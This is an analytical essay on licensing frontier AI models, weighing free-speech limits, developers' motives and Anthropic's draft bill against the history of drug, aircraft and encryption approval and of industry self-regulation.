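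Extending the law to internal use, as Amodei now suggests, would reduce the developer's advantage, though it would not give the public access to anything. Howard's argument is weaker for abilities that favour attackers. If a model makes it easier to design a virus than to produce a vaccine, giving it to everyone helps attackers first. The balance is less clear for hacking, because defenders can use the same model to find flaws and repair them.

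### Regulating models, companies or uses

Howard would regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the models. A law against computer break-ins applies whatever software the criminal used, and the rules for medical devices can cover AI that reads X-rays. This approach works well when the user is a hospital that wants to obey the law, but badly when the user is anonymous or abroad, or when the model causes harm without anyone telling it to.

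Writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, two other critics, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposed regulating companies that spend very large sums on AI research, rather than models that cross a computation threshold. Computation is becoming a less reliable guide to a model's abilities, and some of the greatest risks come from what a company does before it releases anything. The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches, with a threshold for models and tiers for companies.

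A company with good procedures can still produce a dangerous model, so officials would still need to make a decision about Larch 5 even if they regulated the company. Regulation would give them some warning, though, because they would have followed the model since training began. A licensing authority that first hears of a model a month before its launch has only that month to learn about it.

### Expertise and political abuse

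Few people can test a frontier model well, and AI companies pay them more than governments do. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year and a review takes one team six weeks. A team can finish about eight reviews a year, so the authority needs four teams for the 30 applications. That is manageable, which is why the Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing might be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry. The plan fails if companies hire the testers away or if the law counts every small update as a new model.

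Officials could also withhold a licence to punish a developer. The Miami Herald reports that Anthropic had sued the Pentagon three months before the Commerce Department's order forced its models offline. This does not prove retaliation, but a developer in Anthropic's position could reasonably fear it. Critics conclude that the government should not have the power to block models at all. Supporters reply that it already has that power through export controls, and that a statute could require officials to give reasons, meet deadlines and submit their decisions to a judge.

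The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would limit officials, but they could still give another reason. In June the Commerce Department cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the technology, and it might argue that the Act's limit did not cover such a case.

### Open weights from abroad

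American officials who refuse Larch a licence cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing an equally capable model, which anyone in the United States could then download. If American developers are 6 to 12 months ahead, as Amodei estimates, a refusal would keep a dangerous ability from attackers for about that long, and afterwards it would mainly hurt Larch.

A delay of several months can still be worthwhile if defenders use it to repair software. The government could also forbid American cloud companies to host unlicensed foreign models, but this would inconvenience businesses far more than criminals. China's proposed export controls are unlikely to stop Chinese models from being released abroad, because the draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Amodei would combine regulation at home with tighter controls on chips. This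 might lengthen the American lead but would not make a licence enforceable abroad.

### Free speech and prior approval

The First Amendment makes licensing harder in the United States than in most countries. American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraint, stopping speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would damage national security.

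Opponents of licensing can argue that a frontier model deserves similar protection, because its developers choose how it answers, its answers are mostly words, and the public has a right to receive information. Publishing weights looks even more like speech, because courts in the encryption cases of the 1990s treated source code as expression. On this view, a licence that officials can refuse at their discretion would resemble a licence to print books.

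The government would reply that AI models can also take actions that are not speech, such as hacking a bank. Courts allow rules on conduct that limit speech only incidentally, provided the rules serve an important purpose and go no further than necessary. Courts also have not settled whether a model's output counts as speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech.

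The reply is strongest for hacking and loss of control, where the danger lies in what the model does. It is weaker for biological weapons, where the danger lies in what the model tells people, such as how to make a virus. There is some precedent for blocking even dangerous information. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

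A licensing law's procedure may matter as much as its subject. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films, but indicated that such a system could survive if the censor had to go to court quickly and prove that a film was unprotected. If courts applied that rule to AI models, the licensing authority would have to justify a refusal promptly before a judge rather than wait for the developer to sue. Anthropic's draft, which safety advocates attacked for making officials go to court first, would fit this rule better than a law that let officials refuse a licence and left the developer to challenge the refusal. The legally safest design might let officials delay a model's release for a few weeks while a court considers the evidence.

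### Why a company might ask for a law

By the end of November, the heads of several leading AI developers were publicly asking for some regulation, which companies usually resist. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation". A developer can sincerely want regulation and also profit from it.

Suppose precautions cost a developer $1 billion, and taking them alone costs another $3 billion in customers lost to less careful rivals. If the developer values the extra safety at $2 billion, acting alone would leave it $2 billion worse off, so it does nothing. If a law makes every company take the same precautions, the developer keeps those customers and comes out $1 billion ahead. Amodei makes the same point about competition when he says that one defecting company is enough to put the public at risk.

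Suppose a second developer places no value on safety but expects the law to keep out a competitor that would have cost it $1.5 billion. It gains half a billion dollars and supports the same bill. Public support is therefore weak evidence of motive. The details of the bill are better evidence, especially those that would limit its sponsor. Anthropic's October draft is a useful test because it showed what the company asked for in private.

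| Feature | If the aim is to make everyone safer, including the sponsor | If the aim is to protect the sponsor | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Officials license them | Companies can choose lenient ones | Evaluators certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | Officials can act quickly, with review | Officials face a high barrier | Officials must first win in court |
| Later changes | A regulator can tighten the standards | Only Congress can | Only Congress can |
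| State laws | States can go further | Federal law replaces stronger state laws | Replaces state laws on frontier safety |
| Internal risks | The law covers security and AI research | The law covers only products on sale | Covers both, better than the FRONTIER Act does |

On four of the five features, the draft favoured the company. Hashim notes that it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which could have made a dangerous model harder to block than it is now. The draft was in tension with Anthropic's own June plan, which opposed replacing state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as the plan. The plan's full text (Anthropic, 2026) added that obeying the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

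Anthropic's treatment in June explains part of this. The company lost its best models because of a letter that set no criteria for getting them back, so it has reason to want judges involved, even if it cares a great deal about safety. That experience does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves, or why states should lose powers that played no part in the dispute.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft translated the June plan into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, and that a weak draft becomes the starting point for negotiation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety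 bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised changes after the criticism.

Amodei's November principles are much harder on Anthropic. They would let the government block its training runs as well as its products, and let states regulate more strictly in most areas. As Mowshowitz quotes him, they would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. The principles are not yet a bill, and Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that they were poorly received outside Anthropic. The company has therefore not yet had to choose between a strict bill that could pass and a weaker one that would suit it better.

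## How medicines, aircraft and encryption software have been approved for release

Proposals to license AI models often borrow from the rules for products that already need approval. Kevin Hassett compared the White House's plans to drug regulation, and Amodei's idea of government tests comes from aviation. The United States has approved medicines and aircraft for long enough that the system has had both failures and successes. It has also licensed encryption software, which, like model weights, anyone with a copy can duplicate for almost nothing.

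### Medicines before and after thalidomide

Before 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without testing it. In 1937 one firm dissolved a drug in a poisonous solvent, and the mixture killed more than 100 people. Congress then required manufacturers to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a drug was safe. The company could start selling the drug unless the agency objected within 60 days, a period the agency could extend to 180.

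That default could easily have let thalidomide onto the market. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell the sedative, which was already available in some two dozen countries, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. It was her second application, and her supervisors expected no problems with a sleeping pill, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Kelsey found the safety evidence inadequate and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. She still had not approved it in November 1961, when doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects. The FDA estimates that thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries.

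Some of the victims were American, because the 1938 law hardly regulated drugs that companies were still testing. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that 1,200 doctors received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and that about 20,000 patients took the drug. The doctors did not have to tell patients it was experimental. Ten women who took these tablets in early pregnancy had babies with deformities. A law that licensed only the general release of AI models would leave a similar gap, because a developer could still give an unapproved model to thousands of selected customers.

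In 1962 Congress closed the gap and reversed the default. The table draws on Seidman and on the FDA's own history.

| Feature | Law of 1938 | Law of 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| What the manufacturer must show | Safety | Safety and effectiveness, with evidence from well-controlled studies |
| Tests on people | Almost unsupervised | The manufacturer files a plan with the FDA first, and patients must consent |
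| Time for review | 60 days, extendable to 180 | 180 days |
| If the FDA does not decide in time | The company may sell the drug | The company must wait |
| After approval | Almost no control | The company must report harmful effects promptly |

Under both laws, the manufacturer ran and paid for the tests, and the FDA judged the results.

An article from the libertarian Cato Institute (2024) disputes the usual lesson of this story. The FDA had not rejected thalidomide when the news arrived from Europe and might have approved it eventually. The article quotes two drug researchers who believe even the 1962 rules would not have kept it off the market. They may be right about the animal tests of the time. But the new rules on human testing would have made it much harder to casually hand out the millions of tablets that did the damage in the United States.

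### What stricter approval cost

Drug applications became much longer. Seidman reports, for example, that the company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a product in 1938, 430 for one in 1958 and about 72,000 for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

Peltzman (1973) tried to measure what patients had lost under the new law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year containing a compound never sold before from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962, using the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall of 25 to the law.

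In Seidman's summary, Peltzman estimated that patients saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but lost $300–400 million because fewer new drugs and less information reached them. They lost another $50 million because weaker competition raised prices. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on medicines. The 1973 calculation left out safety, so it did not count the benefit of preventing any disasters.

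The FDA at first replied that the number of important new drugs had not fallen. Expert ratings counted against this reply, since they suggested that fewer than 10 per cent of new drugs were ineffective both before and after 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas made a better criticism in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, arguing that Peltzman had blamed the law for everything his equation could not explain. Researchers might have used up the easier discoveries, and advances in safety science might have made testing more expensive with or without a law. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers, and the economist Stanley Lebergott thought this would have reduced risky research even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

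Comparing the United States with Britain partly separates the American law's effect from other causes, because British companies had the same science and thalidomide had injured far more children there. Peltzman notes that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Fear and a shortage of discoveries cannot easily explain this relative decline, so the law probably caused much, though not necessarily all, of the American fall. Britain also had a milder system, in which drug companies promised from 1964 not to market a medicine against the advice of an expert committee. A compulsory licence replaced that promise in 1971.

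Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on the drug. Suppose a drug has a 1 per cent chance of being as harmful as thalidomide and injuring 10,000 people, and an extra year of trials would reveal whether it is. The extra year would then prevent an expected 100 injuries. Patients lose very little by waiting if the drug is one more sedative, but if it would save 2,000 lives a year, the delay does far more harm than good. A regulator may still prefer to wait, because the public can identify the victims of a bad drug but not the people who died waiting for a good one.

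The FDA's reviews were slow partly because it lacked money. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies a fee for each application, on condition that it met deadlines. The FDA hired more reviewers, and the typical approval time for a standard new drug fell from more than two years in 1993 to little more than one by 2001. The fee is now over $4 million. Although drug companies pay their regulator, they cannot switch to a more lenient one, as an AI developer could if it chose its own evaluator. The deadlines may have compromised safety. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data.

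### Where the comparison with medicines breaks down

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure, so a trial can measure whether blood pressure falls and how many patients suffer side effects. A frontier model has no stated use, and evaluators have not agreed on a test that would settle whether one is safe. Attackers also study a model's safeguards to find weaknesses that testing missed, a problem that drug trials do not face. A drug mostly harms the people who take it, who can consent to the risk, whereas a cyberattack carried out with a model harms people who never used it.

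A hosted model is in one respect easier to regulate than a drug. Seidman complained in 1977 that a drug was either banned or available with almost no control over how doctors used it. An AI developer can block one use of a hosted model, allow the rest and monitor both. Drug regulators later controlled the use of thalidomide in a similar way. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, and later for a blood cancer, but only through a programme that registers doctors, pharmacies and patients and requires pregnancy tests. The programme resembles Anthropic's vetted tiers, except that a regulator can enforce it.

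### How aircraft get a certificate

Until 1926, anyone in the United States could build an aeroplane and sell seats on it without federal approval. Today a manufacturer needs a type certificate, which confirms that a design meets the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) published standards. The manufacturer agrees a plan with the FAA, then carries out the analyses, ground tests and flight tests, while the agency reviews the results and joins some of the flights. Certifying a completely new airliner usually takes five to nine years.

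The standards require that a failure that could destroy the aircraft be expected less than once in a billion flight hours, and that no single fault can cause it. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 450 million hours in total, so a failure expected once in a billion hours would probably never happen to any of them.

Proving such a rate by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The comparison with AI is weakest here, because no one can yet divide a neural network into independent parts with known failure rates. An AI evaluator has to rely on tests, and a few thousand tests can't establish that a failure is anywhere near this rare.

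The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to approve work on its behalf. About 1,500 people had this role at Boeing when it was developing the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. The arrangement makes sense because the people who designed a system usually understand it best, but the manufacturer pays their salaries and sets their deadlines.

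### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX was the twelfth variation on an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, and Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the same aircraft had narrowly avoided crashing the day before, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. The captain did not mention the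 switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not learn of them. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

A rule against single faults should have barred this design, but it did not apply because Boeing had classified an MCAS failure as less than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to do so in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, but the company did not tell the FAA. Boeing also had a commercial reason to play the system down. It was selling the MAX as an aircraft that pilots of older 737s could fly without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if they turned out to need it.

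Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had followed the rules. The House report treats this as the most damning fact, because it means a "compliant airplane" crashed twice in five months. It blames regulatory capture as well as Boeing's mistakes. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the FAA's conduct after the first crash supports much of the criticism. The agency estimated in an internal analysis that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, and it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

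Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and managers who pressure them face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The agency must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond before delegating approval of a new critical system.

### What delegation means for a regulator that knows less

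This last change addresses the central weakness, which was that the classification of MCAS determined which tests it had to pass. Boeing's employees did not have to falsify a test to get it approved. AI developers make a similar decision when they judge whether a model has crossed one of their own danger thresholds. A licensing authority could leave most of the testing to the developer or a private evaluator, but it would need to make that judgement itself, with access to the raw results.

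Penalties for hiding flaws cannot fully replace knowledge of them. If revealing a flaw would cost a company $1 billion and there is a 5 per cent chance that anyone else will discover it, only a penalty above $20 billion would make hiding it cost more, on average, than revealing it. The MAX crisis cost Boeing about that much, and in 2021 the company also agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. The prospect of such losses did not deter Boeing, probably because its decision-makers did not expect a crash. An AI developer that believes its model is safe would be just as hard to deter.

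The authority can at least make it easier for employees to tell it what they know. Safety staff at AI companies have complained anonymously to journalists, whereas an engineer who acts for the FAA has an official duty to report to the agency.

Aviation authorities also have an advantage after approval because they can ground every aircraft of a given model, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. Airlines cannot hide or copy an airliner. A hosted AI model is even easier to withdraw, but an open-weight model is harder because anyone who has the weights can copy them and run the model on their own hardware.

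### Voluntary review of encryption research

Until the 1970s, governments did most serious work on codes. When university researchers began publishing strong encryption methods, the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, worried that other governments would adopt them. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes clumsy early efforts to limit publication. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned an engineering society that papers at its conference might violate arms-export law, but the conference went ahead. The following year, the Patent Office ordered the computer scientist George Davida to keep an encryption device secret or risk two years in prison. The office gave no justification and withdrew the order after protests.

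A study group made up of academics and the NSA's general counsel then looked for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review and proposed that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain any changes it wanted as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could ask a five-member committee for its opinion, and could publish anyway.

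By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and it resolved those concerns with the authors. Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy this success. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject as well as they did. Frontier AI also has few developers, but officials cannot assume that they understand a new model as well as its maker does. Waiting also hurt academics far less than it hurts an AI company.

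The NSA feared that a single "blockbuster" paper might slip through voluntary review. Davida, the group's only dissenter, feared that voluntary review would be a first step towards compulsory review, much as Dean Ball predicted of the White House's programme for AI models in 2026. Review of academic papers never quite became compulsory. But the government already had compulsory powers over exports, and in the 1990s it used them against researchers as well as companies.

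### Licences to export encryption software

American law treated encryption software as a munition, so a company needed a licence to sell it abroad. The Commerce Department took over licensing of non-military encryption products from the State Department in 1996. The department's official test was whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy, which gave applicants almost no guidance.

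In practice, approval depended largely on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Officials readily allowed 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. Key length was easy to measure, like the computation used to train an AI model, but the limit soon went out of date. In January 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of university computers. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work, yet a purpose-built machine broke one in less than three days in 1998.

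The limit did lasting damage because American companies built deliberately weak encryption into products for foreign customers, and many websites still supported it long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using this weak encryption.

The controls also failed to keep the software from spreading abroad. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries through the internet. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years but brought no charges. Supporters later printed the program's source code as a book, because the rules covered disks but generally not paper. Volunteers overseas then scanned it back into a computer.

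### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in California, wrote an encryption program whose source code filled less than four printed pages. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the code, its instructions in English, or an academic paper about it. The department dropped this requirement for the paper only after he sued in 1995.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority found that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, so requiring a licence to publish encryption source code was a prior restraint on speech. The licensing standard left officials free to refuse any application. They had 90 days to decide, but could avoid the deadline by referring an application to the president, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.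 The dissenting judge thought encryption code was mainly a way to make a computer do something, and that exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech.

The court withdrew the ruling that September so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in 2003 because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

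The ruling would have given AI developers only limited help even if it had survived. It depended on source code being written for people to read, and the judges expressed no view on object code, the version that a computer runs. Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code, so the dissent's reasoning fits weights better. The majority's complaints about procedure are more useful to a developer, because the Commerce Department's June 2026 directive to Anthropic also lacked clear criteria and a deadline for restoring access.

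### How the controls loosened

In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to private customers almost anywhere, after a technical review. A company could start selling 30 days after submitting a complete request unless officials told it otherwise. Congress had abolished the same default for medicines, but it carried less risk for encryption because the review's stated purpose was to classify products, not to delay or refuse them. Programmers who published source code for free use did not have to wait for a review and only had to send the government a copy or the web address. That October, the Bureau dropped the 30-day wait for some destinations.

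The US government gave up most of its control over encryption partly because foreign companies could already sell strong encryption, so the rules cost American firms sales without keeping the technology from anyone determined to get it. Restrictions on any AI model may have a similar effect once an open-weight equivalent exists.

A frontier AI model is easier to control than encryption software until someone publishes its weights. A skilled programmer could rebuild Bernstein's program from a written description, but a description of a frontier model is of little use without enormous computing power. Published weights, however, are easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and downloads in about 22 hours over a home connection of 100 megabits a second.

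Strong encryption and AI models also differ in the dangers they pose. When officials lost control over the spread of strong encryption, it mainly became harder for the NSA to read messages, and encryption protected far more people than it endangered. The harm could be much greater if they lost control over the spread of a model that could design a virus, so even a short delay would be worth more.

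### Approving the next version

All three systems needed rules for changes to approved products. A drug company must apply again to sell its product for a new use. An aircraft manufacturer can amend an old certificate, and many parts of the design then don't have to meet the newest standards, which is how the 737 MAX kept so much from the 1967 original. The encryption rule of 2000 was the simplest. A company that had only lengthened the key could release the new version once one of its officials certified in a letter that nothing else about the encryption had changed.

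An AI developer could not honestly sign such a letter. More training can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking. Each important version therefore needs new tests, and they have to be quick. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and was selling Fable 5.2 by November. The FDA now takes about a year to review a standard new drug, so at that pace it would still have been reviewing Fable 5 when Fable 5.2 was ready. The government cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 after a 12-day preview, which suits the speed of the industry far better but leaves much less time to discover what a model can do.

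## What happened where scientists and industries restrained themselves

Medicines, aircraft and encryption came under compulsory approval. In other fields, scientists and companies limited their own work before a law required it, as AI developers have. Five well-documented cases are a pause in genetic engineering, a code of conduct for chemical companies, inspections that nuclear operators arranged for themselves, safety consultations on genetically modified food, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

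### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and multiply the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. After colleagues objected, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, postponed an experiment that would have made such bacteria.

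In April 1974 Berg gathered a small group of leading scientists, including James Watson. In July, in an open letter in *Science*, they asked researchers everywhere to put off the experiments that looked most dangerous, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from animal viruses. Other genetic research could continue. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no violation came to light.

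No law was pending when the scientists stopped. They also lost little by waiting, because few laboratories could do the experiments, nobody had a product to sell, and the letter promised a conference to settle the rules. However, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how an early experiment that alarmed some scientists also encouraged entrepreneurs. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, but this didn't require running any of the postponed experiments.

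About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975. They replaced the seven-month moratorium with precautions that depended on the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Scientists would still put off a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's biomedical research, issued guidelines in 1976 that grew out of the conference, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia.

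The guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money, which the NIH could withdraw if they broke the rules. A company using its own money could legally ignore them. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city. Congress considered bills to do the same nationally but passed none, partly because scientists lobbied against them and new evidence suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared. In this case the threat of a law followed the scientists' restraint and may have resulted from it, since their warning had alerted the public.

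Competition soon put pressure on the guidelines. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing a Harvard team to isolate the insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public learned of the incident only months later.

The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978. No known disaster has come from recombinant DNA, but the precautions may have had little to do with that, because the experiments were probably much safer than they seemed in 1974.

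### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a gas that killed thousands of people. Two years later, Congress required American factories to report the toxic chemicals they released each year, and the government published the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. The chemical industry was therefore already subject to this law when its trade association introduced Responsible Care in 1989. Members had to adopt codes on matters such as preventing accidents, reducing pollution and talking to neighbours.

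Basta, writing in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, mentions the view that the programme began as a defensive move to "head off an avalanche of regulation". Nash gives a broader explanation for such codes. Companies can get much of the benefit of a trade association without joining it, so an association that imposes duties on its members risks losing them. Associations have imposed such duties mainly in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy, where one company's conduct damages the reputation of the rest.

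By the late 1990s the association had nearly 200 members, which made about 90 per cent of America's basic chemicals. Each member assessed its own progress and reported it to the association. The association could expel a company for ignoring the codes but had never done so.

The Toxics Release Inventory let outsiders test whether the programme worked. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members' factories with those of chemical companies that had not joined, over several years, to see which group improved faster. King and Lenox weighted each factory's releases by toxicity and adjusted for its size and line of business, so that a large plant did not seem more polluting merely because it produced more.

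The industry as a whole became cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties. Emissions are an incomplete measure of the programme, which began after an accident, because a company might have prevented leaks and explosions while hardly changing its routine pollution. But members had also promised to reduce pollution.

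*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two problems that could explain the result. One is free-riding, in which some companies enjoy the improved reputation without doing the work. The other is adverse selection, in which the companies with the worst records have the most to gain from joining. If customers and officials cannot tell careful members from careless ones, both benefit equally from membership, though the careless ones do much less work.

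The study helped change the programme. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Members later also had to have their management systems audited. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits the research with helping improve the programme.

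A later study of the original version, covering the years up to 2001, was even less favourable. The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Neither study tested the audited version. Both relied on public data that the companies did not control. Without such data, the industry could have cited its overall improvement as proof that Responsible Care worked.

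### The nuclear operators' institute

On 28 March 1979 a stuck valve and operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The accident released little radiation but badly damaged public trust. Wallace (2011), a former nuclear executive, writes in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that 100 plants were cancelled afterwards and no new licence was issued for 32 years. Wallace blames the accident, though rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand had already led companies to cancel many orders.

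According to a National Academies volume from the period, an industry committee recommended a permanent institute to improve how companies ran their nuclear plants. By the end of 1979 the companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and were paying for it themselves. INPO trains staff, analyses accidents and sends teams of experienced operators to evaluate every American nuclear plant.

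INPO keeps its evaluations from the public but uses them to embarrass executives in front of their peers. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, it shows chief executives a ranking of their companies from best to worst at an annual conference. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 history of the institute, presents INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the executives' belief that an accident at one plant could ruin them all.

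Even the safest company has a reason to help pay for inspections of the others if an accident at any of them would hurt them all. Suppose an accident would cost each of 50 companies $1 billion, and that inspections costing $100 million a year reduce the annual chance of an accident by 1 percentage point. If the companies split the bill equally, each pays $2 million a year and avoids an expected loss of $10 million. No company would pay the full $100 million alone, so they need an institute that collects from everyone.

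The commentator Devanney attributes INPO's influence to insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor's owner must contribute if an accident at any other American reactor costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. But in 1979 the law capped the contribution at $5 million per reactor, much less than a company stood to lose if the public turned against nuclear power. Devanney's stronger point is that a plant that refused to join INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, even though membership is voluntary in theory.

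INPO is also backed by a licensing authority, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can fine an operator or shut down its plant. In 1987 the NRC shut down Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting enough change. After the shutdown, INPO sent the owner's board a harsh assessment of the company's management, and the top two executives left. Pressure from other companies was much more effective once the regulator had stopped the plant from earning money.

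American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88 per cent in 2000, which suggests that companies ran them much more reliably. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. INPO's evaluators and the NRC both missed a serious danger at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

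### Consultation on genetically modified food

Since 1994, the FDA has invited developers of new genetically modified crops to consult it before selling food from them, though most such food does not require its approval. The developer submits a summary of its safety evidence, the FDA asks questions, and the consultation ends when the agency writes that it has no further questions. The letter does not certify that the food is safe, and the developer remains legally responsible for it.

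In 2001 HHS, the federal health department, reported that all the genetically modified food and feed on the American market had gone through this voluntary consultation process first. Such complete participation in a voluntary scheme is rare. Cochran gives one reason in *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods*. A developer that completes a consultation gets a credential stating that it has met the "prevailing standard of care", which would help it defend itself if someone later sued over the food.

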